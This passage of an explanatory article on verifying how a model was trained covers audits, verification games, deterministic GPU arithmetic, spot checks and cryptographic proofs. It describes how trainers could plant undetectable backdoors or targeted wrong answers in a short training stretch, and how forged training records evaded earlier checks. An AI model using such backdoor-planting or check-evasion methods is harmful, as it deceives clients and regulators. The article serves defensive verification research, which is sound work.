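# Checking that a model was trained as claimed: trusted auditors, second providers and cryptographic proofs

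## What a claim about training says, and who checks it

Verifiable training is the problem of checking how a machine-learning model was trained. Training a large model takes more hardware than most organisations own, so many of them buy it as a service. The client sends data and instructions to a trainer, a company that runs the computation on its own machines and sends back a model. Regulators also set rules for training runs that they cannot watch. Clients and regulators both depend on the trainer's own account unless they can check it. Researchers have developed three ways to do so: a neutral auditor can repeat all or part of the training, a second company can do the same job for comparison, or the trainer can attach a cryptographic proof to the result.

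*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a typical case. An education start-up wants to fine-tune Llama-70b, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by training it further on the start-up's own teaching material. It lacks the processors, and perhaps the staff, to do this itself, so it pays a trainer. The trainer could stop early and bill for the full run. It could also add extra data, some of it false, or tamper with the model so that certain prompts produce a political message. The start-up receives a file of 70 billion numbers that doesn't show how they were produced.

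Often the client does not even get the model file. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that clients of services such as OpenAI's hand over data and settings, and can then use the tuned model only through a programming interface. Customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's service. Honest providers suffer too, because they cannot show that they kept to the contract.

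### A run as a chain of steps

Training proceeds in steps, and each step is a function:

$$(\theta_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(\theta_t, s_t, B_t, r_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights before step $t$, the numbers that training adjusts. $B_t$ is the batch, the small set of training examples used in this step. $r_t$ is the seed for the program's random choices, and $s_t$ is the internal state of the optimizer, the routine that computes how far to move each weight. The function $U$ contains everything else the client and trainer agreed on: the code, the layout of the network, and settings such as the learning rate. In each step, the program runs the batch through the model, measures the error, computes the gradient (how the error would change if each weight moved a little), and moves the weights to reduce the error.

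A usable checkpoint has to hold the optimizer state as well as the weights, because nobody can repeat a training step from the weights alone. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and its optimizer keeps a running total of past gradients. At each step, the optimizer shrinks the old total by a tenth, adds the new gradient and subtracts 0.1 times the result from the weight. If the gradient is 3 and the running total is 0, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. If the weight and batch are the same but earlier steps have left a running total of 5, the new total is 0.9 × 5 + 3 = 7.5 and the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.25.

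A run is a chain of such steps, each starting from what the previous one produced. The chain can be long even for a small model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,957 steps for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The whole run is correct if the trainer began from the agreed weights, computed every step correctly, and began each step from exactly the output of the step before. An auditor can check one step without checking the others, provided the trainer has kept a training record, meaning the data order, code, seeds and checkpoints from which someone else could repeat the work.

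### Four different claims

"We trained the model as agreed" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The start-up mostly cares about the *procedure claim*, which is that the trainer ran the declared chain of steps and did nothing else to the weights. Doing nothing else matters as much as running the steps, because a trainer that performs every agreed step and then edits the weights has broken the contract.

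A *data claim* is narrower and states only that certain data was, or was not, used in the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that an auditor can target an examination of the model much better after learning whether the training data included, say, texts on writing software exploits. Showing that a document was left out is considerably harder than showing that it was used, because the trainer has to account for every batch in the run instead of just pointing to the step that used the document. A claim that data was left out is therefore close to the full procedure claim.

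Regulators and treaty partners may care more about a *compute claim*, that the total amount of computation stayed under a limit. The amount of computation in a run depends largely on the size of the model and the quantity of data, so a verified data claim helps to verify a compute claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would record how much computation the chips performed, guard against double counting, and support claims that the chips did not perform certain operations. A compute claim is difficult to verify because it covers more than a single run, and a regulator cannot use even a flawless record of one run to rule out another on undeclared machines.

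Finally, a *property claim* concerns only the finished model, for example that it answers 90% of a set of algebra questions correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys cryptographic proofs for several of these claims. One kind lets a trainer show that a particular checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs that an auditor chose, and the work this takes does not depend on the number of training steps. Another lets the trainer show that every training step limited the influence of each example and added a promised amount of random noise, a technique for protecting the privacy of the people in the data. This second kind covers only part of the procedure claim.

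Verifying a procedure claim also settles the data claim for the same run and shows how much computation the run used. It does not settle any property claim, because a run can follow the contract and still produce a poor tutor, or break the contract and produce a good one.

### Why tests of the finished model are not enough

Testing takes few resources and is the right tool for many property claims. It cannot settle the procedure claim, because many different training runs produce models that pass the same tests. If the trainer stopped with a tenth of the run left, the start-up's model might score a little lower than it would have after the full run, but the start-up has no way of knowing what that score would have been.

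Testing can also miss rare behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that has a provider train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily measure accuracy by trying the classifier on applications it held back from training. But a random sample hardly ever contains the unusual inputs on which a model might misbehave. If the classifier fails on one application in a million, a test on 10,000 random applications has about a 1% chance of including a failure. Testers who deliberately search for failures do better than random sampling, but Jin and colleagues object that such tests cover only known threats, and that even a clean result does not show whether the trainer followed the contracted procedure.

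Tests also have a limit in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give some classifiers hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since narrowed this result by proving that behaviour planted only through the labels of training data cannot have this protection against a defender who has enough examples of the inputs that trigger it. The proof does not address how a defender would get those examples.

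Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that checks on the training itself must cover the random choices as well as the code and the data, which is why the seed is one of the inputs of a step. The client can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it drew the numbers fairly, or several parties can generate them together, in which case only one of them needs to be honest.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

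A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. At two bytes per weight, the start-up's model fills 140 gigabytes, and changing a single bit produces an entirely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can check that their models are identical by comparing the 32-byte hashes.

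A commitment uses a hash to show that a value was chosen by a certain time and has not changed since. Before training starts, the trainer sends the start-up a hash of the order in which it will use the data. If it later presents a different order, the hashes will not match. But a hash alone does little to hide a value that is easy to guess. A learning rate is probably one of a few dozen round numbers, and anyone can hash them all and look for the match. The trainer therefore appends a long random string to the value before hashing it, and discloses the string only when it reveals the value.

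A Merkle tree lets a trainer commit to many items with a single hash. Suppose the trainer has saved eight checkpoints. It hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then a single value, the root, which it sends to the client. Later the client asks for checkpoint 5. The trainer sends it with three hashes: that of checkpoint 6, the combined hash of 7 and 8, and the combined hash of 1 to 4. The client hashes checkpoint 5, combines the result with these three in turn, and checks whether the final hash matches the root. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. A tree over all 80,957 steps of a run like Open-1B would need 17 extra hashes, or 544 bytes.

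Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge describe how good a check is, and an old textbook example illustrates all three. Anna has two balls, identical except that one is red and the other green, and she wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ. Ben shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, Anna always answers correctly, so the check is complete, meaning that a true claim passes. If the colours were the same, she would have to guess, and her chance of answering correctly in twenty rounds out of twenty would be 1 in 1,048,576. The check is therefore sound, meaning that a false claim passes only with a stated small probability. It is also zero-knowledge, because Ben becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is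 red.

For training, Choi and colleagues express the first two properties as conditions on the checker. It must accept an honest record with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and reject, with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, any false record that an adversary could feasibly compute, where both deltas are far below one half. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers proofs of training for a popular kind of decision-tree model, sets a stricter standard. Anyone who produces a valid proof must have a dataset from which the declared algorithm derives the model, and the proof must reveal nothing about the dataset or model beyond the commitments to them.

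"Soundness" can cover very different degrees of assurance. In a cryptographic proof, it rests on a theorem and the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests, which take little compute, are not provably robust. The tests caught every attack that had been published at the time, which is useful but weaker evidence.

### Why two honest runs disagree

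Computers train models using floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. They round after every operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. If the arithmetic were exact, the start-up could have somebody repeat the job from the training record and compare hashes.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three numbers in FP16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning: $a = 65504$, $b = -65504$ and $c = 1$.

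$$(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1$$
$$a + (b + c) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

In the second line, $b + c$ should be −65503, but FP16 can't represent that number. FP16 values of this size are 32 apart, so the sum rounds back to −65504 and the 1 is lost.

Training consists largely of very long sums of this kind, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each of them among many units that work in parallel, in a way that depends on the chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the standard software libraries choose among many routines according to the type of GPU and the shape of the calculation. A single device will usually produce the same result each time, but two designs may use different routines. The specialised matrix units inside NVIDIA's GPUs also round in undocumented ways that vary from one generation to the next. Badash and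 colleagues computed one small product, whose exact value is 0.002, on two NVIDIA models and got 0.0020 on the A100 and 0 on the L40S. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), the documentation for NVIDIA's cuDNN library states that none of its routines guarantee identical bits across architectures.

Such small discrepancies grow during training because each step starts from the output of the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier and the small language model GPT-2 on three types of GPU, with the same software version, the same seed and every setting for deterministic operation switched on. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, but runs on different types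 moved further apart and produced models that can have similar overall accuracy yet answer individual questions differently.

This makes it hard to check a run by comparing hashes, because even a tiny difference in the weights gives a completely different hash. Two honest trainers with different hardware will produce hashes as unlike as those of an honest and a dishonest trainer. A checker can instead compare the weights themselves and allow some tolerance, but this also gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. The other approach is to make the arithmetic agree exactly. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation repeats itself on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, where it gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. They achieved bitwise reproducibility for Open-1B by fixing the order of every sum, but training ran at about a fifth of the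 speed of ordinary optimised software. Badash and colleagues don't change how the trainer's GPU computes, and instead reproduce its matrix arithmetic bit for bit on an ordinary processor.

### Three kinds of checker

A client or regulator choosing among these methods needs to know what passing a check establishes, what the check costs, who pays for it, and whom everyone still has to trust.

An auditor who replays training verifies only the part it replays. Choi and colleagues note that a government replaying everything would need to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined. The auditor must also be honest and keep the trainer's secrets, since it normally sees both weights and data. Comparing the results of two providers roughly doubles the cost, and when they disagree, a referee must determine which is wrong. However, according to Xia and colleagues, this approach needs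 only one honest provider among several. A cryptographic proof requires trust only in the mathematics and the software that implements it, not in the trainer or any third party, but the trainer must do the extra computation to produce it. In one recent system that Xia and colleagues describe, proving a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even though only a small add-on to the model is being trained.

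Attested hardware, a processor that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what code it ran, can support some of these checks. Jin and colleagues use it to replay parts of a run without showing the client the weights. Attested hardware is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but it shifts trust to the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it also shifts trust to whoever guards the machine against physical attack.

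None of these methods can show that the declared procedure or the data were good. Allen and colleagues make the same point about authenticated data feeds, which can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it rained. If the start-up's teaching material contains wrong chemistry answers, a perfect check will confirm that the trainer trained the model on them. Donaghy and colleagues concede that even their exact audit does not remove a model's biases, though they say it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That seems optimistic, because an auditor can have every training document and still not know what the model learned from them.

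The check also covers nothing before the declared run. The start-up's run begins with the published Llama model, so any flaws Llama already had remain. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that verification suits a client who buys only computing power. But a start-up without machine-learning staff will probably let the trainer choose the training procedure too, and a check can then confirm only that the trainer followed the procedure it chose.

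## An auditor who reruns the whole training

The start-up can check a procedure claim most directly by having an auditor repeat every training step from the training record and comparing the result with the trainer's. If the results match, the trainer did what it declared. A mismatch shows only that one of the two runs went wrong, and the trainer can claim it was the auditor's.

Srivastava and colleagues built a scheme that settles such disputes. It finds the first point where the two runs differ, so someone with very little computing power can repeat the short stretch of training there and see who is right. They adapted it from a "verification game" that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed for blockchains in 2019. In that game, one party carries out a large computation and another may challenge the result.

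The scheme involves a trainer, a client, an auditor and a referee. Srivastava and colleagues call the referee a judge, and it could be an actual court. The referee can make at most about one pass through the training data, but it can penalise the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm.

Researchers call this kind of scheme optimistic because nobody repeats any work until a client becomes suspicious. If political messages start appearing in the algebra lessons from the start-up's tutor, the start-up asks the auditor to challenge the trainer.

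### Ten rounds to find the first difference

During training, the trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals. It makes these hashes the leaves of a Merkle tree and delivers the root along with the model. If challenged, the trainer also gives the auditor everything needed to repeat the run. The auditor trains the model again, hashes its own weights at the same intervals and builds its own tree. If the two roots match, so does every checkpoint, and the audit is over. The start-up should also hash the model file it received and compare the result with the last leaf, since a trainer could train the model correctly and then deliver a different one.

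Suppose the run has 1,024 checkpoints, one every five steps, and the trainer's and auditor's roots differ. The trainer discloses the two hashes directly below its root, one covering checkpoints 1 to 512 and the other 513 to 1,024. The auditor checks that they combine to give the root, so the trainer can't invent new values at this stage, and then compares the left hash with its own. If the left hashes agree, the first 512 checkpoints are identical and the first difference is in the right half; otherwise it is in the left half. The two parties then repeat this on the half that contains the first difference. The table shows the search when the runs first differ at checkpoint 700.

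| Round | Checkpoints compared | Hashes | Search continues in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

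After ten rounds, the trainer has disclosed twenty hashes, totaling 640 bytes. The two parties agree on checkpoint 699 and disagree on checkpoint 700. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds one round, so a run with a million checkpoints would need twenty rounds. A trainer that refuses to answer within the agreed time fails the audit.

The referee now loads checkpoint 699, confirms that its hash is the one both sides accept, runs the next five steps and hashes the result. This hash will match that of whichever party computed those steps correctly. The referee has repeated five of the 5,120 steps, about 0.1% of the run.

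In the published algorithm, the leaves contain hashes of only the weights. These hashes are enough to find the disagreement, but repeating a step with most modern optimizers also requires the optimizer state. The trainer would have to hash that state too, or the two sides could argue about what it was at the start of the disputed step.

The search also protects an honest trainer from a careless or corrupt auditor. An auditor that reports a fault has to point to two neighbouring checkpoints, and the referee then repeats the steps between them. If the trainer did everything correctly, the referee will get the trainer's hash. The client can also bring in a second auditor to see whether it agrees with the first.

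An auditor who reports no problem gives no comparable evidence, since it could skip the work and claim that the roots match. The client can prevent this by withholding the trainer's root until the auditor has submitted its own.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

All of this assumes that two honest runs give identical hashes, which they normally don't if the auditor's GPUs differ from the trainer's. One could allow a tolerance instead, as Jin and colleagues do in their scheme, which recomputes short stretches of a run. The errors they measured stayed well within the tolerance but grew as the stretches became longer. In a rerun of the whole training, the errors can grow over thousands of steps, and the tree search can't use approximate matches anyway.

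Srivastava and colleagues make the two runs agree exactly. Both parties calculate in a more precise number format than the client requested, then round the results to the client's format after each layer of the network. The experiments used 64-bit calculations rounded to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the longer format, so rounding removes nearly all of them.

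The remaining cases occur when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded ones. Suppose values are rounded to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. Rounding has turned a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1, which later layers and later steps will magnify. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded. The auditor reads "down" in the log, rounds 2.5001 to 2, and the runs agree again.

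But if the auditor copied every rounding choice, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer computes 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor computes 1.9999. The auditor's own rounding would correctly give 2, but following the trainer's "down" would give 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when a value's distance from its rounded value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise logs "ignore".

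The best threshold depends on the type of layer. To find it, Srivastava and colleagues ran random inputs through each type on pairs of different GPUs, collected the values that the two GPUs rounded differently, and chose the highest threshold that still covered all of them. The threshold is a fraction of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, with 0.5 as the halfway point. It was 0.305 for convolutions, the main operation in image models, 0.465 for ordinary linear layers and 0.499 for normalisation layers. If values are spread evenly over the gap, the trainer logs a direction for about 39% of a convolution's outputs, 7% of a linear layer's and 0.2% of a normalisation layer's. Because these thresholds come from measurements, an honest auditor could still get a different result on a GPU type with larger discrepancies than those tested.

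Random numbers could also differ between GPU types. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch, the software library they used, generated the same random numbers from the same seed on every GPU type only for lists of up to 40,960 values. An older GPU began to differ from the others at 40,961 values, and the RTX 2080 Ti began to differ at 69,633. The researchers avoided the problem by joining shorter lists.

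### The experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested the scheme on two models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch with 100 passes through 50,000 small pictures. They also fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Shakespeare. Trainer and auditor used every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. In every pairing, the two runs produced exactly the same weights. When the auditor rounded without consulting the log, the two models' weights diverged.

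With unoptimised prototype code, a ResNet-50 step took the trainer 28 seconds and the auditor 31, compared with 24 seconds without rounding or disk writing. A GPT-2 step took the trainer 11 seconds and the auditor 13.5, compared with 8. The trainer therefore needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. Srivastava and colleagues name the extra time for higher-precision arithmetic as a further limitation, so the slowdown compared with ordinary training may be larger than these ratios.

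Each log entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", and five entries fit into one byte because they have only 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. This packing cuts the log for one GPT-2 step from 92 MB to 22 MB, and zip compression reduces it further to 18–20 MB. A run of 10,000 such steps would still leave a log of 180–200 GB. An earlier protocol that saves the model's weights at every step would need 2.78 GB per step, or 27.8 TB for the same run.

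ResNet-50 needs a larger log, at 91 to 96 MB per step. Its full training took about 78,000 steps, so a complete log would fill roughly 7.5 terabytes, although the model itself takes up less than 100 MB. The size of the log depends on how much data passes through the network and how many values each layer produces, and only a little on the number of weights.

The auditor needs almost none of the logged values. It made only 20 to 25 corrections per step, fewer than one for every million values logged. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded away six more bits, the auditor needed no corrections and the models' accuracy did not change, though training took longer. They suggest that a trainer could greatly shrink the log by predicting where two GPUs' results will differ, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

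Srivastava and colleagues did not test distributed training, in which many GPUs work on one model and combine their gradients over a network. Companies train every large language model this way, and combining the gradients adds more sums whose order can vary. The largest model tested has about one six-hundredth as many parameters as the start-up's Llama-70b, and each GPT-2 step processed only 512 tokens. The results show that different GPUs can produce identical results for a complete training run, but not whether the method would work for the job used to motivate it.

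### What the auditor gets to see

The start-up can hire several auditors instead of finding one whom everybody trusts. One honest auditor among them is enough to detect any deviation that changes the weights, because the referee can check that auditor's evidence independently. But each auditor has to rerun the whole training, so a panel of three costs three times as much as one.

The trainer, however, has to trust every auditor with its secrets. An auditor needs the training data, the network's structure, the settings, the seeds and the rounding log, and by the end of the rerun it has a complete copy of the model. The start-up's trainer can probably accept this, since the Llama weights are public and the only secret is the teaching material, which belongs to the client. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers has much more to lose. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge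 that in such cases the scheme works only with auditors the company agrees to show its weights to, which in effect lets the trainer veto who checks it.

The rounding log also requires a little trust in the trainer. A trainer that knew the auditor's GPU type could try to influence the result through the few rounding choices the auditor copies, though it could only pick among models that correct training on the agreed data might have produced. Srivastava and colleagues found that the weights of two models trained on different GPU types were 1.1 units apart, compared with 133.2 for two models trained on the same data in a different order. They infer that such manipulation poses little risk to a client who would accept any random data order, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

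### What a second run costs

A full rerun costs about as much as the original training, so the start-up would pay more than twice the normal price if it had every order audited. Auditing only one order in twenty would add 6.5% to 8.5% to the average cost, based on the measured slowdown of 1.3 to 1.7. But the trainer doesn't know which orders the start-up will challenge, so it has to keep a rounding log for all of them. That adds 20% to 40% to the cost of every order, which is more than the audits themselves would add.

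Repeating the training is much harder for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite published estimates of 60 to 120 million dollars for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024. An auditor who repeated the run would have to spend the same amount. Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and few organisations other than the trainer's competitors have a cluster of that size. With 2,048 of these GPUs, the auditor would need eight times as long as Meta did. The most expensive runs of 2026 probably exceed these figures.

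Rounding logs would also become unmanageably large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count six sets of intermediate results per layer, which come to about 35 GB for every 2,048 tokens in a model of this size. They estimate the whole run at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 15.6 trillion tokens under the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token. At 1.6 bits per logged value, the log for these results alone would take up about 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes). A better choice of what to log might reduce this rough figure considerably, but even a thousandth of it would be 27,000 terabytes.

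### Deterministic training on identical GPUs

An auditor who uses the same type of GPU as the trainer does not need the log. Both must then use software that always adds numbers in the same order, which takes extra time, mainly in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others.

To compute the gradients for attention, a GPU divides the work among more than a hundred processing units, many of which contribute to the same totals. In the fastest mode, each unit adds its contribution as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions changes from run to run, and the rounding errors change with it. FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, also has a deterministic mode in which the units add their contributions in a fixed order, so some must wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this waiting reduces the speed of the gradient computation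 by up to 37.9%.

Qiang and colleagues cut much of the waiting by reordering the work. Suppose four units contribute to four totals. If all of them start with total 1, three have to wait. In the new schedule, the first unit handles the totals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the second in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and each later unit starts one total further along. No two units add to the same total at the same time, and the order of the additions is still fixed. On NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, this and a related schedule made the deterministic gradient computation up to 1.28 times as fast. If the largest slowdown and the largest gain occurred in the same case, deterministic attention would run at about 79% of the ordinary speed. Because attention gradients are only one part of training, a complete layer block of a model became only about 5% faster on average. In one test with very long texts, the new schedule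 was slightly slower than the old one.

The results of ten repetitions of the same gradient computation differed by up to a few ten-thousandths with the ordinary method and were identical with the deterministic one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much determinism slows a complete training step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, once with ordinary software and once with every component in a deterministic mode. With texts of 2,048 tokens, a step took 531.8 milliseconds with ordinary software and 540.3 in deterministic mode, which is 1.6% longer. The slowdown rose to 3.9% at 4,096 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192 tokens, mostly because of attention. If the same percentages held for a 100-million-dollar run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, determinism would add between 1.6 and 8.2 million dollars.

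The measured results may not hold for the largest models, because the test setup did not use tensor parallelism, which is common in training them. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs inside one machine share the work of every layer and add up their partial results. For messages above 128 MB, NVIDIA's standard communication software did not give repeatable sums at full speed, and the settings that made the sums repeatable cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say in one passage that this could add 6% to 10% to the time for a training step, and in another that the effect is likely small because the GPUs can compute while they communicate. Neither estimate comes from a test of complete training steps. The researchers propose special software for these sums.

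An overhead of a few percent is small compared with the rerun itself, but the auditor has to own or rent the same type of GPU as the trainer. The much slower software that Donaghy and colleagues used for Open-1B avoids this restriction.

### Can a company keep all its software deterministic?

People who work on verification disagreed sharply about this in 2026. Sceptics point out that exact repetition depends on all the software: the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between machines, the compiler, any custom routines and the system that delivers the data. If any one of these behaves differently between runs, the repetition fails. Some operations have no deterministic version. Much of the software comes from hardware makers who don't publish the code, so a trainer can't fix it, and any update may break the match unnoticed. For as long as the audits continue,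 a company would have to freeze all its software or retest it after every change. Honest companies would bear this burden too, and some would move their work to machines that no auditor watches.

Defenders reply that identical results are already normal under the same conditions. In their experience, common software for running finished models gives exactly the same results each time, and real randomness arises only when several processors add to the same number in an unpredictable order. To reproduce a result, an auditor needs to know the order of the additions, which reveals few trade secrets. Defenders also think that developers want determinism for their own purposes, because it makes training more stable. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, since engineers use it to find out why a run has gone wrong.

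A client can't assume that even a finished model will repeat its output exactly. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered the same input repeatedly on a GPU, and 16 of 20 repetitions matched the first answer token for token. Software updates can also change results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites a notice by the software company Red Hat, which documents that a basic exponential function gives slightly different results in different versions of the standard Linux maths library.

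The sceptics have since accepted that running finished models deterministically is less of a burden than they had thought. But they still object to it for training, where determinism is not the default and each step depends on the one before.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. An audit of a single run requires only that the exact software versions it used stay available, and a trainer can store those with the rest of the training record. The experiments with GPT-2, Llama 7B and Open-1B suggest that this is feasible. The sceptics' case seems strong if a regulator demands exact repeatability from every run in a data centre, year after year, because nobody has yet demonstrated that.

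Even deterministic software can't prevent hardware faults. Processors occasionally compute a wrong value without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. They estimate that a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's takes around ten million GPU-hours, so it would contain between 100 and 1,000 of these events.

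In the verification game, a single hardware fault could convict an honest trainer. The search would lead to the first checkpoint after the fault, and the referee would repeat the steps and confirm the auditor's hash. All later checkpoints would also differ, so the auditor would have to restart from the trainer's faulty checkpoint to examine the rest of the run. An auditor whose own hardware failed would look like a false accuser. The parties to a frontier audit would therefore have to agree beforehand how many isolated faults to excuse, though a dishonest trainer might try to pass off a deliberate change as one.

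The start-up faces a lower risk. If its order occupies 64 GPUs for a day, it uses 1,536 GPU-hours, and the chance of a silent fault is between 1.5% and 15%.

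## An auditor who checks only samples of the run

An auditor can avoid most of the computation of a second training run by replaying only a random sample of the original run. For this spot check, the trainer divides the run into intervals of, say, 100 steps and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. After training, the trainer commits to the whole training record by sending the client the root of a Merkle tree. The random numbers that select the intervals are drawn only after this commitment. The trainer gives the auditor the checkpoints at both ends of each selected interval and the data used between them, and the auditor confirms that these files match the root. The auditor then loads the first checkpoint, replays the steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

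If the trainer knew before committing to its records which intervals the auditor would check, it could compute those honestly and invent the rest. The random numbers used to choose the intervals can come from the auditor or from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh, unpredictable numbers at fixed times. The trainer must also get only one attempt, or it could keep committing to new records until the draw missed the false parts.

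The record has to describe one continuous run, from the agreed weights to the delivered model. Otherwise, a trainer could present valid intervals from one run and deliver a model from another. An auditor can check that the run is continuous by comparing hashes, without replaying anything. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a spot-check system for scientific work and acknowledge that their protocol does not yet include this comparison.

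### How many intervals to replay

Call an interval false if an honest replay from its first checkpoint does not lead to its second. Suppose a run has $K$ intervals, $b$ of them are false, and the auditor replays $q$ intervals chosen at random. The first choice misses every false interval with probability $(K-b)/K$. If it does, $K-1$ intervals remain, and the second choice misses with probability $(K-b-1)/(K-1)$. Multiplying the probabilities for all $q$ choices gives the chance that the auditor finds nothing, so the chance of detection is

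$$P = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{q-1} \frac{K-b-j}{K-j} = 1 - \binom{K-b}{q} \Big/ \binom{K}{q}$$

When the auditor samples only a small part of the run, the chance of detection is close to $1-(1-b/K)^q$. The table shows how many of 1,000 intervals the auditor has to replay for a 95% chance of detection.

| False intervals | Intervals to replay |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

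When cheating is widespread, the number of replays needed to detect it depends on the proportion of false intervals and hardly at all on the length of the run. If a tenth of the intervals are false, 29 replays are enough whether the run has 1,000 intervals or a million. A trainer that wants to save a tenth of its computing costs has to leave out about a tenth of the work, and the start-up's auditor would probably catch it by replaying less than 3% of the run.

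A targeted change can be much smaller, because its purpose is to alter the model and not to save work. If it affects a single interval, the chance of detection is $q/K$, so for a 95% chance the auditor has to replay 950 intervals out of 1,000, which saves almost nothing compared with a full rerun. Replaying later intervals does not reveal the change, even though it affects all the weights that follow. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit*, a trainer that alters the weights once can compute every later step correctly from the altered weights.

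Harmful changes can be brief enough for an auditor who checks only samples to miss. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, manipulated 100 steps of a 10,000-step run so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer to one input. They succeeded with all ten inputs they tried on an image classifier and all ten on a language model, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the run were divided into 100 intervals, such a change could fit into one of them, and an auditor who replayed five at random would miss it 95% of the time.

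A spot check is therefore good evidence that the trainer did most of the declared work, but weak evidence that the trainer did nothing else. The procedure claim includes both, and the second matters more to a client worried about political messages in its algebra tutor.

### Forged records

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced spot checks of this kind in 2021 under the name Proof-of-Learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, and reasoned that only the party that trained it could produce a plausible record of the training. The checker reran the training intervals in which the weights had changed most and accepted the record if its results were close enough to the saved checkpoints.

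Within two years, other researchers had produced false records that passed this check and took less computation than honest training. Broadly, the forgeries exploited both the trainer's freedom to choose its starting weights and data and the tolerance allowed in the comparison.

Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with Proof-of-Training-Data, which is meant to resist any forger with a feasible amount of computation. Proof-of-Learning only had to resist forgers who used less computation than the original training. In Proof-of-Training-Data, the trainer has to fix the random seed and the order of the data before training begins, so it can no longer pick convenient values afterwards.

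Choi and colleagues also added a test of the model's memory. A language model fits text it has just been trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, they measure

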